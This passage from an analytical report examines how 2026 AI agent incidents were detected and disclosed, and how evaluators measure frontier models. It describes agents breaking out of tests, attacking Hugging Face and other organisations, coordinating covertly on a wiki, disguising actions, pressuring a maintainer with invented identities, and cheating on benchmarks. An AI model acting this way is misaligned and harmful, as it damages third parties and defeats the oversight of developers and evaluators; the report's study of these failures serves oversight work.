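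On 27 June, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also says that its expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI already knew what the monitor needed to find, which weakens this evidence. The method may also work less well on newer models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

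### What METR could check

OpenAI brought in outside investigators at the end of July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and described what they learned in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

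The outside investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning that week. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

Most of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's own investigation or its safeguards. However, several OpenAI researchers told them that models had been improvising message boards since at least May, which supports OpenAI's account of the first signal.

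METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also says it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgment calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is direct evidence that an evaluator weighs future access when it decides what to publish, as assumed in the volunteer's dilemma.

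The attack and the investigation could also have shared a flaw, because both involved GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The records were too long for people to read, so METR relied on the model to search and summarise them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. At least 7% of the records contained actions that agents had disguised, though every example METR found was a small and obvious trial.

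### How long the other incidents took

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, the earliest in April. Anthropic's instructions said the models had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

In tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations over four days in July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The gravest of these targeted an open-source project, where an agent used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept malicious code.

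Starting in May, OpenAI's agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers and used it to share ways of cheating on their tasks. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers discovered the edits in late August and that Reuters published the story on 4 September. The researchers identified the agents from account names and internet traffic. That evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI has since acknowledged the wiki activity.

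The table also includes the intrusion at an Australian Medicare portal and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It gives the lag as a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed by | Affected parties told | Made public | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from its own side | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July | 16 July | About 2 days | About 3 days |
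| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 3 days | Up to 7 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | 10 September | By October | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
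| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | October | 72 days | 9 days |
| German wiki | From May | Outside researchers, late August | Unknown | 4 September | 3–4 months | Unknown |

Detection took longer than notification in four of the six rows that give both lags. The exceptions are Hugging Face's own discovery and AISI's tests, where both lags were a week or less. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took at least 44 of those days, more than half the delay, to detect the intrusion. It then took at least ten days to notify the government, longer than any other notification lag in the table.

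Hugging Face and AISI noticed their incidents within about three days because their security systems raised alerts at the time. People found Anthropic's three cases and the wiki months later by searching old records. Of the incidents in the table, only Hugging Face's and AISI's would meet the seven-day detection target that public health officials use for outbreaks.

Even AISI was partly lucky, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. Its alert came from general security monitoring that detected unusual data leaving the building's systems. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

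AISI took longer to tell others. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, that an OpenAI model had taken two of the 19 actions (OpenAI, 2026). AISI published its account the next day, according to Cyber Daily. By then it had also notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project.

### Outsiders saw the damage but not its source

OpenAI's automated tools raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July, although staff did not grasp the importance of the first. Press coverage often gives the impression that outsiders catch what developers miss. TNW wrote that breakouts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had been found by manual audits and outside researchers, "and not once by automated detection". That is true of the wiki and of Anthropic's three cases, but wrong about OpenAI.

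The Hugging Face incident is the only one in the table that outsiders clearly noticed first. Outsiders published first both there and in the wiki case, but OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the Reuters story and may have learned of it before the researchers did. Developers themselves found the Medicare intrusion, the police tip and the three break-ins. The two victims Anthropic reached before publishing its account had not noticed anything. An outsider's tip did expose the contractors' unauthorised access to Anthropic's models in April.

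Outsiders were better at noticing that something was wrong than at finding out what it was. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Moderators on the German wiki deleted some of the agents' pages, and the agents set up backups. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code from AISI's test. In Philadelphia, a spam filter caught the false tip.

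In each of these cases, a person or program outside the AI companies dealt with what looked like ordinary spam or hacking. Nothing available to them suggested a badly contained AI test, and the matter would have seemed closed once the package or message was gone. The same fragmentation occurs in the invented story of the escaped model, where what each monitor saw had a harmless explanation. If PyPI's staff had known whose package they were removing, Anthropic could have learned of its broken test environment that day.

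In most of these cases, the outsiders clearly noticed before the organisations running the agents did. PyPI removed the package before Anthropic's review, and the spam filter acted on the first night. The open-source maintainer probably challenged the code before AISI's alert, since the agent had time to respond by disguising its earlier activity and AISI shut everything down within an hour.

### One disclosure led to the next

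OpenAI's public statement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins.

Evidence of the earliest break-in had been in Anthropic's files since April. Finding it took about a day once someone looked, so the long delay in detection came from not looking sooner. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Neither checked in time, possibly because each relied on the other, though nothing published so far shows that this was the reason.

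On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a similar exercise. OpenAI made the incident public on 4 August. The timing suggests that Anthropic's notice led Irregular to discover the case, though Irregular was also investigating and could have found it independently.

AISI's alert on 28 July was not part of this chain, because it came from AISI's own systems. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July described an attack by AI agents in some detail, but it did not prompt Anthropic's review. Anthropic started only after another developer said that its own models had escaped from a test. A developer reading about an unidentified attacker could assume that a criminal was responsible, but would find it harder to dismiss the same failure at a direct competitor.

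OpenAI's statement helped uncover break-ins that OpenAI knew nothing about, at organisations that did not know they had been attacked. This makes an early disclosure more valuable than the volunteer's dilemma suggests, because in that model one party speaks and everyone benefits from the same warning. OpenAI gained little from those discoveries, so it had less incentive to publish than the benefit to others justified.

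### Tests as a source of incidents

Irregular ran the tests in which Claude attacked three organisations, an OpenAI model attacked a website, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies. One contractor's mistakes therefore affected at least three developers, making this the clearest common-cause failure of the year.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real website, and OpenAI describes the same coincidence in its case. The two companies' models may have attacked the same site, although neither company names it. If they did, only Irregular could have seen that the attacks were connected, because each developer had records of only its own model.

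A shared tester does damage when its environment is faulty, but it can also see things that no single developer can. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. From its own records, OpenAI would have seen only a token of unknown origin, and the other developer would have seen only that its agent had left one behind. AISI had both pieces of information because it was testing both models.

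AISI's failure was different from Irregular's. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them which uses were allowed. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. That is about 1,900 times the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's review, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI counted milder actions and its figure comes from a single hard challenge that some agents wrongly believed they could not solve by permitted means.

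Incidents also came from developers' own testing and training, so it would be a mistake to blame outside testing in particular. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI calls the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models, came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. The earliest message boards appeared in training. Testing with safeguards off is risky whoever does it. No one has published how many tests outside evaluators and developers run, so the public cannot compare the two groups' accident rates.

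### How the label decided who was told

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it, but kept quiet about the German wiki until Reuters reported it. The reason seems to be how OpenAI classified the two incidents. According to SiliconANGLE, the attack went through an ordinary process for security incidents. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of *misalignment* (model behaviour that the developer did not intend or want), which it had already described in its research.

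In both cases, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used someone else's service to communicate and cheat. The wiki's owners suffered much less harm than Hugging Face, so less urgency was fair. But if a developer says only that models sometimes misbehave, the operator of an affected website doesn't learn that it has a problem, and other developers have less reason to search their own records. CTech noted that OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited until after the report, though OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

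OpenAI then widened its search. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI tells an organisation when OpenAI's models may have bypassed security controls, made a service unavailable or otherwise harmed a website through misaligned behaviour. It now treats clutter left on public websites, such as the wiki messages, as a category of harm called "agent spam".

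OpenAI sends these notices as it finds cases and generally withholds the recipients' names, leaving them to decide whether to go public. The policy is defensible because a victim may have good reason not to reveal a weakness, but it prevents outsiders from calculating detection or notification lags for most of these cases. The table above covers the incidents that someone chose to publish, which may have been more serious or easier to explain than the rest.

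Telling victims one at a time also does little to help other developers. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident that test environments had leaked, but it would have learned nothing from a private notice to a university. After the wiki story, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment, and Fortune reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

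### Cases nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually detected, so the true average lag is probably longer. Anthropic's review, for example, covered only hacking tests, so it would not have found the police tip, which came from a model doing example tasks on ordinary web pages. AISI is still auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

Some misbehaviour is also hard to recognise in a transcript. In a report published in May, before the summer's incidents, METR analysed 44 cases of misaligned behaviour. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, about 25 involved deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled users even on closer review. In one case an agent widened the margin of error on a result it had obtained by cheating, to make the result look plausible. The analysis includes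 only deceptions that somebody caught, so more convincing ones would be missing.

Comparing the results of two separate searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain hidden, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had found 40 affected websites and outside researchers had found ten, five of which were also on OpenAI's list. OpenAI would then have found half of the researchers' cases. If it had also found half of all cases, the total would be about 80. This estimate would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find conspicuous cases like the wiki. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such an estimate while the names of the websites are secret, but a trusted body could compare the lists in confidence.

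METR may come closest to filling that role. Anthropic and AISI both said they were arranging for METR to review their incidents too. Its researchers could then look for patterns across three organisations' records, though each agreement may limit what they can see and publish. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months, so its reviews would help more to explain past incidents than to stop one in progress.

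### Would one owner have been faster?

No incident had a single owner with access to all the evidence, so whether one would have helped is partly guesswork. OpenAI's on-call staff came close to filling that role on 27 June, and they let the test continue. They had the authority to decide but didn't know that another team had seen the same behaviour a month before. That knowledge would have given them evidence of a pattern rather than an oddity in one test. They might still have judged it harmless, since the leaders who learned of the takeover on 5 July allowed tests to resume within two days.

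A body with authority over both companies' evidence might have saved several days in July. Suppose Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to such a body on 13 July and had already found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs. The body could have asked OpenAI at once, and the companies' exchange on 20 July shows that matching the evidence would have taken a day or less. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July, so the warning would have come too late to protect it. But OpenAI could have stopped its agents by about 14 July, five days before they broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

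## When several monitors measure the same AI model

The AI skills that make a break-in possible grow over months, so monitors can warn of that growth by testing each new model and forecasting what later ones will do. Several monitors often examine the same model, but the overlap adds little if they rely on the same tests or the same information.

### Claude Mythos Preview: one name, two versions

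Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers hacking puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* repeats the attack with a newer version of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines scores from about fifteen hacking *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test problems. Anthropic described its own tests in a system card, the document it publishes with each new model.

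| Monitor | Version | Result | Limit of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Early | Time horizon of at least 16 hours | No reliable figures above 16 hours |
| AISI, April | Early | 73% success on expert puzzles; network attack completed in 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders on the network |
| AISI, May | Newer | Same attack completed in 6 of 10 attempts, and a harder one in 3 of 10 | Six longest timed tasks solved every time |
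| Epoch AI | Newer | About seven months ahead of the trend | Could be anywhere from three to 13 months |
| Anthropic | Released | All 35 puzzles from a public benchmark solved every time | Nearly all its hacking tests now too easy |

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch AI traced much of the dispute to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the one that partners received was much better. Many of the benchmarks were also so easy for both models that a model better at hacking could hardly score higher. Epoch AI's comparison added information that no single test had provided, mostly by checking which version each tester had used.

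METR and AISI agree more closely about the pace of progress. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. This is useful confirmation because each organisation wrote its own tasks and timed its own experts. But both measure difficulty by how long humans take, so both could be wrong in the same way if human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI models. AISI's own estimate was eight months in November 2025, so it changed in three months by far more than the current gap between the two figures.

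Journalists drew different conclusions from AISI's April report. Computing presented it as a warning in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, while Quinn wrote in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the question was still unsettled. The report supports both readings, because AISI found that the model could take over a small, badly defended network but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a good defence. An official who read only one of the articles could have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which one.

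The last column of the table is more worrying than the press coverage. The same model reached the limits of some of the tests run by METR, AISI and Anthropic. They had built those tests separately, but few of the tasks would take a human expert more than a day or two. Once a model passes nearly every task, a monitor can report only a lower bound on its ability. Another monitor with tasks of the same length would have had the same problem.

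METR's "at least 16 hours" is compatible with two very different outside estimates. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the model's scores on other tests to predict a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used similar scores and arrived at 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from the new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

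### GPT-5.6 Sol: one test, three answers

A single monitor can also produce very different figures from the same test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

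| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve falls to 50%. Only a few tasks are very long, and those few largely determine a strong model's time horizon. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of these tasks.

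METR considered none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's usual method put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. A reader who saw only the highest figure would think Sol was far ahead of both. Publishing all three was more honest than choosing one, but a government that needs to know whether Sol is dangerous learns little from a range of 11 to 270 hours.

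A second evaluator with its own tasks might have narrowed the range, because Sol's tricks exploited flaws in particular tests. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

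On 26 June, METR also wrote that it found some reassurance in Sol's bad behaviour, because if OpenAI noticed and reported overt cheating and concealment, it would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring" of models in internal use. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue despite the agents' message board, and in July OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. An outside evaluator that judges a developer's monitoring by the incidents the developer reports can't see the incidents the developer missed. METR acknowledged a similar limit when it wrote that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems.

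The software used to run a test can affect the result as much as the scoring method. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra scored 99.9% with software that rival developers couldn't use and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral version. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to a monitor worried about misuse, since a skilled attacker would use the best software available.

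### Two reports of one measurement

Matching figures from different sources sometimes come from the same test. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so the same number on both websites is not independent confirmation. When METR corrected a mathematical mistake in March 2026, every chart that had copied the old numbers needed correcting too.

Anthropic's system card reports that an unnamed outside tester saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that no other leading model had finished, but fail on a network that simulated industrial equipment. AISI reported the same two results in the same month. The tester was probably AISI, in which case the system card and AISI's report describe the same tests.

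Epoch AI's combined hacking score also reuses other monitors' measurements, including AISI's and those of several developers. Averaging many tests reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them, but it can't correct a fault that most of them share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported results from one of the benchmarks, which comes from the contractor Irregular. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that these results were comparable, but all four developers' results still rely on the same test.

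### Faults in tests that everyone uses

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 problems in real software, and automatic tests check their solutions. Developers and outside monitors long treated it as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark had this flaw.

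If a perfect programmer would fail 16% of the problems, scores will level off at about 84%, and every laboratory that runs the benchmark could mistake this plateau for a slowdown in AI progress. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. The two faults may partly cancel out, but nobody could know by how much without examining the problems.

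Epoch AI reported a similar fault in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. A corrected edition in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Anthropic found that its own version of the public hacking benchmark had marked successful attempts as failures. Wrong answers in the marking scheme usually make models look weaker than they are, so faults like these are more likely to delay a warning than to cause a false alarm.

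In all three cases, someone found the fault by checking the questions or the marking. Auditing a test that everyone uses is therefore a second check worth funding, and often a better one than running the test again. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better as a result could mislead every monitor that relies on testing.

### How often graders agree

Researchers have begun to measure agreement between the automatic graders that decide whether a model passed a test. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four methods on 2,160 attempts at customer-service tasks. One method was the benchmark's built-in scoring, and another was a *judge*, a language model that assesses the attempt. People use these two methods interchangeably, but the two gave the same verdict only 56.2% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

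When the same judge graded an attempt twice, its verdicts agreed 98.2% of the time. This check measures only consistency, so a tester who relied on it alone could mistake a consistently wrong judge for a reliable one.

*Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build complete web applications, compares human and AI graders step by step. Human reviewers agreed with one another on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with the humans on about 85%, but GPT-5.2 agreed on only 36%. GPT-5.2 cost about a sixteenth as much to run as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a tester who chose a grader by price could have picked a much worse one.

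These figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes graders share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the human reviewers on 13.6% of steps and Gemini on 15.3%. Assuming each step is graded pass or fail, both would be wrong on about 2% of steps if their mistakes were independent. But they agreed with each other on about 86% of steps, so both must have been wrong on nearly 8%. The beta factor, the share of each model's mistakes that the other also made, was therefore roughly 50%, compared with 2% for Knight and Leveson's programs.

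The two Claude models shared mistakes at about the same rate, so choosing a grader from another company did not make the errors more independent. However, the estimate treats the human reviewers as correct, and they disagreed with one another on 6% to 11% of steps. Some of the shared mistakes were probably on steps that were ambiguous or that the humans misjudged.

These studies compare graders of single attempts. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of organisations, such as one measuring how often METR and AISI reach the same conclusion about the same version of a model. Such a study would be hard to do at present because the organisations rarely ask the same question.

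### Access, money and staff

Outside evaluators may use different tests but still depend on the same few companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that leading developers control the terms of independent evaluation whether or not they invite it. Evaluators they invite can have conflicts of interest, and uninvited ones lack information and money. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees', but there are already disagreements over what those evaluators may publish.

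METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days in September under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) says Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about Sol that rested on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

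Evaluators also share funders and former employers. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation previously called Open Philanthropy, has funded Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI. People with similar backgrounds may overlook the same dangers, though former employees also know where to look inside a developer. No study has measured which effect is larger.

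A second monitor's assessment can be much more valuable when that monitor has more access. In April Anthropic reported in its system card that its models' scores on a combined capability index were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on how the periods are divided. After interviewing those involved, Anthropic attributed this to human researchers, but it withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In June Anthropic made a similar judgement about the model's successor, Mythos 5, and said METR's testing was consistent with that judgement.

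METR then spent months investigating Anthropic from the inside. It published its findings in November, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

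The two accounts roughly agree about the speed, but both used versions of Epoch AI's capability index, so their agreement is weak confirmation. METR added more about the cause, which it could investigate only because it had access to the company. Its conclusion doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in April, since later models may account for much of what METR found. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check either explanation.

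### Forecasters who err together

Forecasters are less independent than they look. They need no access to unreleased models, but they read the same published results and often one another's forecasts. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. Independent errors would largely cancel out in a median, so an error this large in one direction suggests that many of the experts shared it.

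A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. If every pair of forecasters' errors has a correlation of r, averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between forecasters (r) were 0.3, a number invented for illustration, ten forecasters would be worth 2.7 independent ones and 300 would be worth only 3.3, which is about the limit (1/r) for any number of forecasters. A government that wanted better forecasts would gain more from adding a few people who use different evidence than from adding hundreds who use the same evidence.

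Different groups of forecasters disagree widely, so they can't all be making the same error. thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and that the result put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid change. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same scenario greatly overestimates AI, based on data from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would predict.

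Both could be right, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real research is messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR found this divide in its newer tests. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The institute's experts may therefore have underestimated benchmark scores without underestimating how much real work AI could do.

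The evidence is also divided between companies. METR saw confidential records at Anthropic, while Naam made little use of Anthropic data because the company had not published enough detail. Comparing the same measures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might show that the forecasters disagree about AI less than they appear to, and that part of their dispute arises because they saw data from different companies.

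## Proposals for assigning responsibility for AI warnings

A body with access to records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could settle part of the forecasters' dispute. In July it could also have matched Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's. Some proposals made since the summer would create such a body. Others would keep the existing monitors and try to make them look more closely, warn sooner or ensure that their warnings get a response.

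### One central owner

The US government's plan for a single reporting channel grew out of a minor incident. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to disclose such incidents at once. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

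At its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. He described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Force's recommendations to the president are not due until early 2027. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

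Other proposals name other agencies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a plan to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres from cyberattacks. That plan treats AI companies as targets, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an AI company. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require the largest developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If all three plans went ahead, the United States would have three lead agencies, and developers might not know which one to contact.

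A central owner would mainly help with the third step, telling someone who can act, and would also be responsible for combining evidence. The volunteer's dilemma supports this idea, because a sole owner has nobody to wait for. The case histories are less encouraging, since the NCTC in 2009 and WHO's director-general in 2014 both had the job and still failed to act in time.

The Force could come under political pressure, as WHO did. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, described its goal as ensuring that "we continue to win" in AI and do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. An official with both aims might hesitate to raise an alarm that would delay an American company's best model.

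### The case for several centres

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared having one international AI body with having many in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drawing on the history of bodies for trade, security and the environment. A central body has more political power, spares countries the expense of attending many forums, and makes it harder for governments and companies to choose whichever forum suits them. But such bodies are slow to set up and change, and if one fails or falls under the industry's influence, no other body is in place. A central body may also have to choose between weak rules that many countries accept and strict rules that few do. The paper concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that a bad one that is hard to replace could be worse.

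That work was about institutions that make rules, and receiving warnings is a much narrower job. The worry about failure still applies, because a single recipient can undo the benefit of having several monitors. If the three hypothetical monitors that together catch 97.3% of dangers all report to one agency that responds properly to 80% of real alarms, only 78% of dangers get a proper response, and adding monitors could not raise that above 80%. With two agencies that each respond properly 80% of the time, independently of each other, the figure is 93%. If each agency relaxed because the other was there, its rate could fall to about 55% before the pair did worse than one agency responding at 80%.

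It may be best to make one agency responsible for responding to alarms and send a copy of every alarm to a second agency, whose only job is to check after a fixed time that the first has responded. The second agency has no reason to wait for the first to speak, because its job is to notice when the first hasn't responded.

Another way to have several recipients is to divide warnings by subject. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that cybersecurity agencies might receive reports about hacking, and biosecurity agencies reports about biological dangers. They say a recipient needs to keep secrets, understand the technology, have the authority and staff to respond, and be independent. Specialists should recognise a danger in their own field sooner than a general office would. But if an agent broke into a laboratory's computers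 to copy a dangerous protocol, the case would fall under both subjects, and each agency could think it belonged to the other.

Several agencies have already handled one warning together. US developers recently told the government that their models had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), three government offices assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. The offices published that conclusion on 2 December without naming the affected systems. Nobody has published the dates of the disclosures, so the response time is unknown. The companies were also reporting a discovery, which is much easier than admitting a mistake.

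The government has also built a single entry point for one kind of signal. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. Three departments and agencies run it. It checks each report, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to those who can fix them. Reports of misbehaving AI agents could go through a similar clearinghouse, which could match reports from two companies that describe the same event. Removing duplicates would need care, though, because a second independent report is also evidence that the first was right.

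*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, what it can see and how well it can respond. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should act first when several parties qualify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) matches unsolved problems to the organisations best placed to solve them, but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the project manageable.

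### Near-misses and the example of aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

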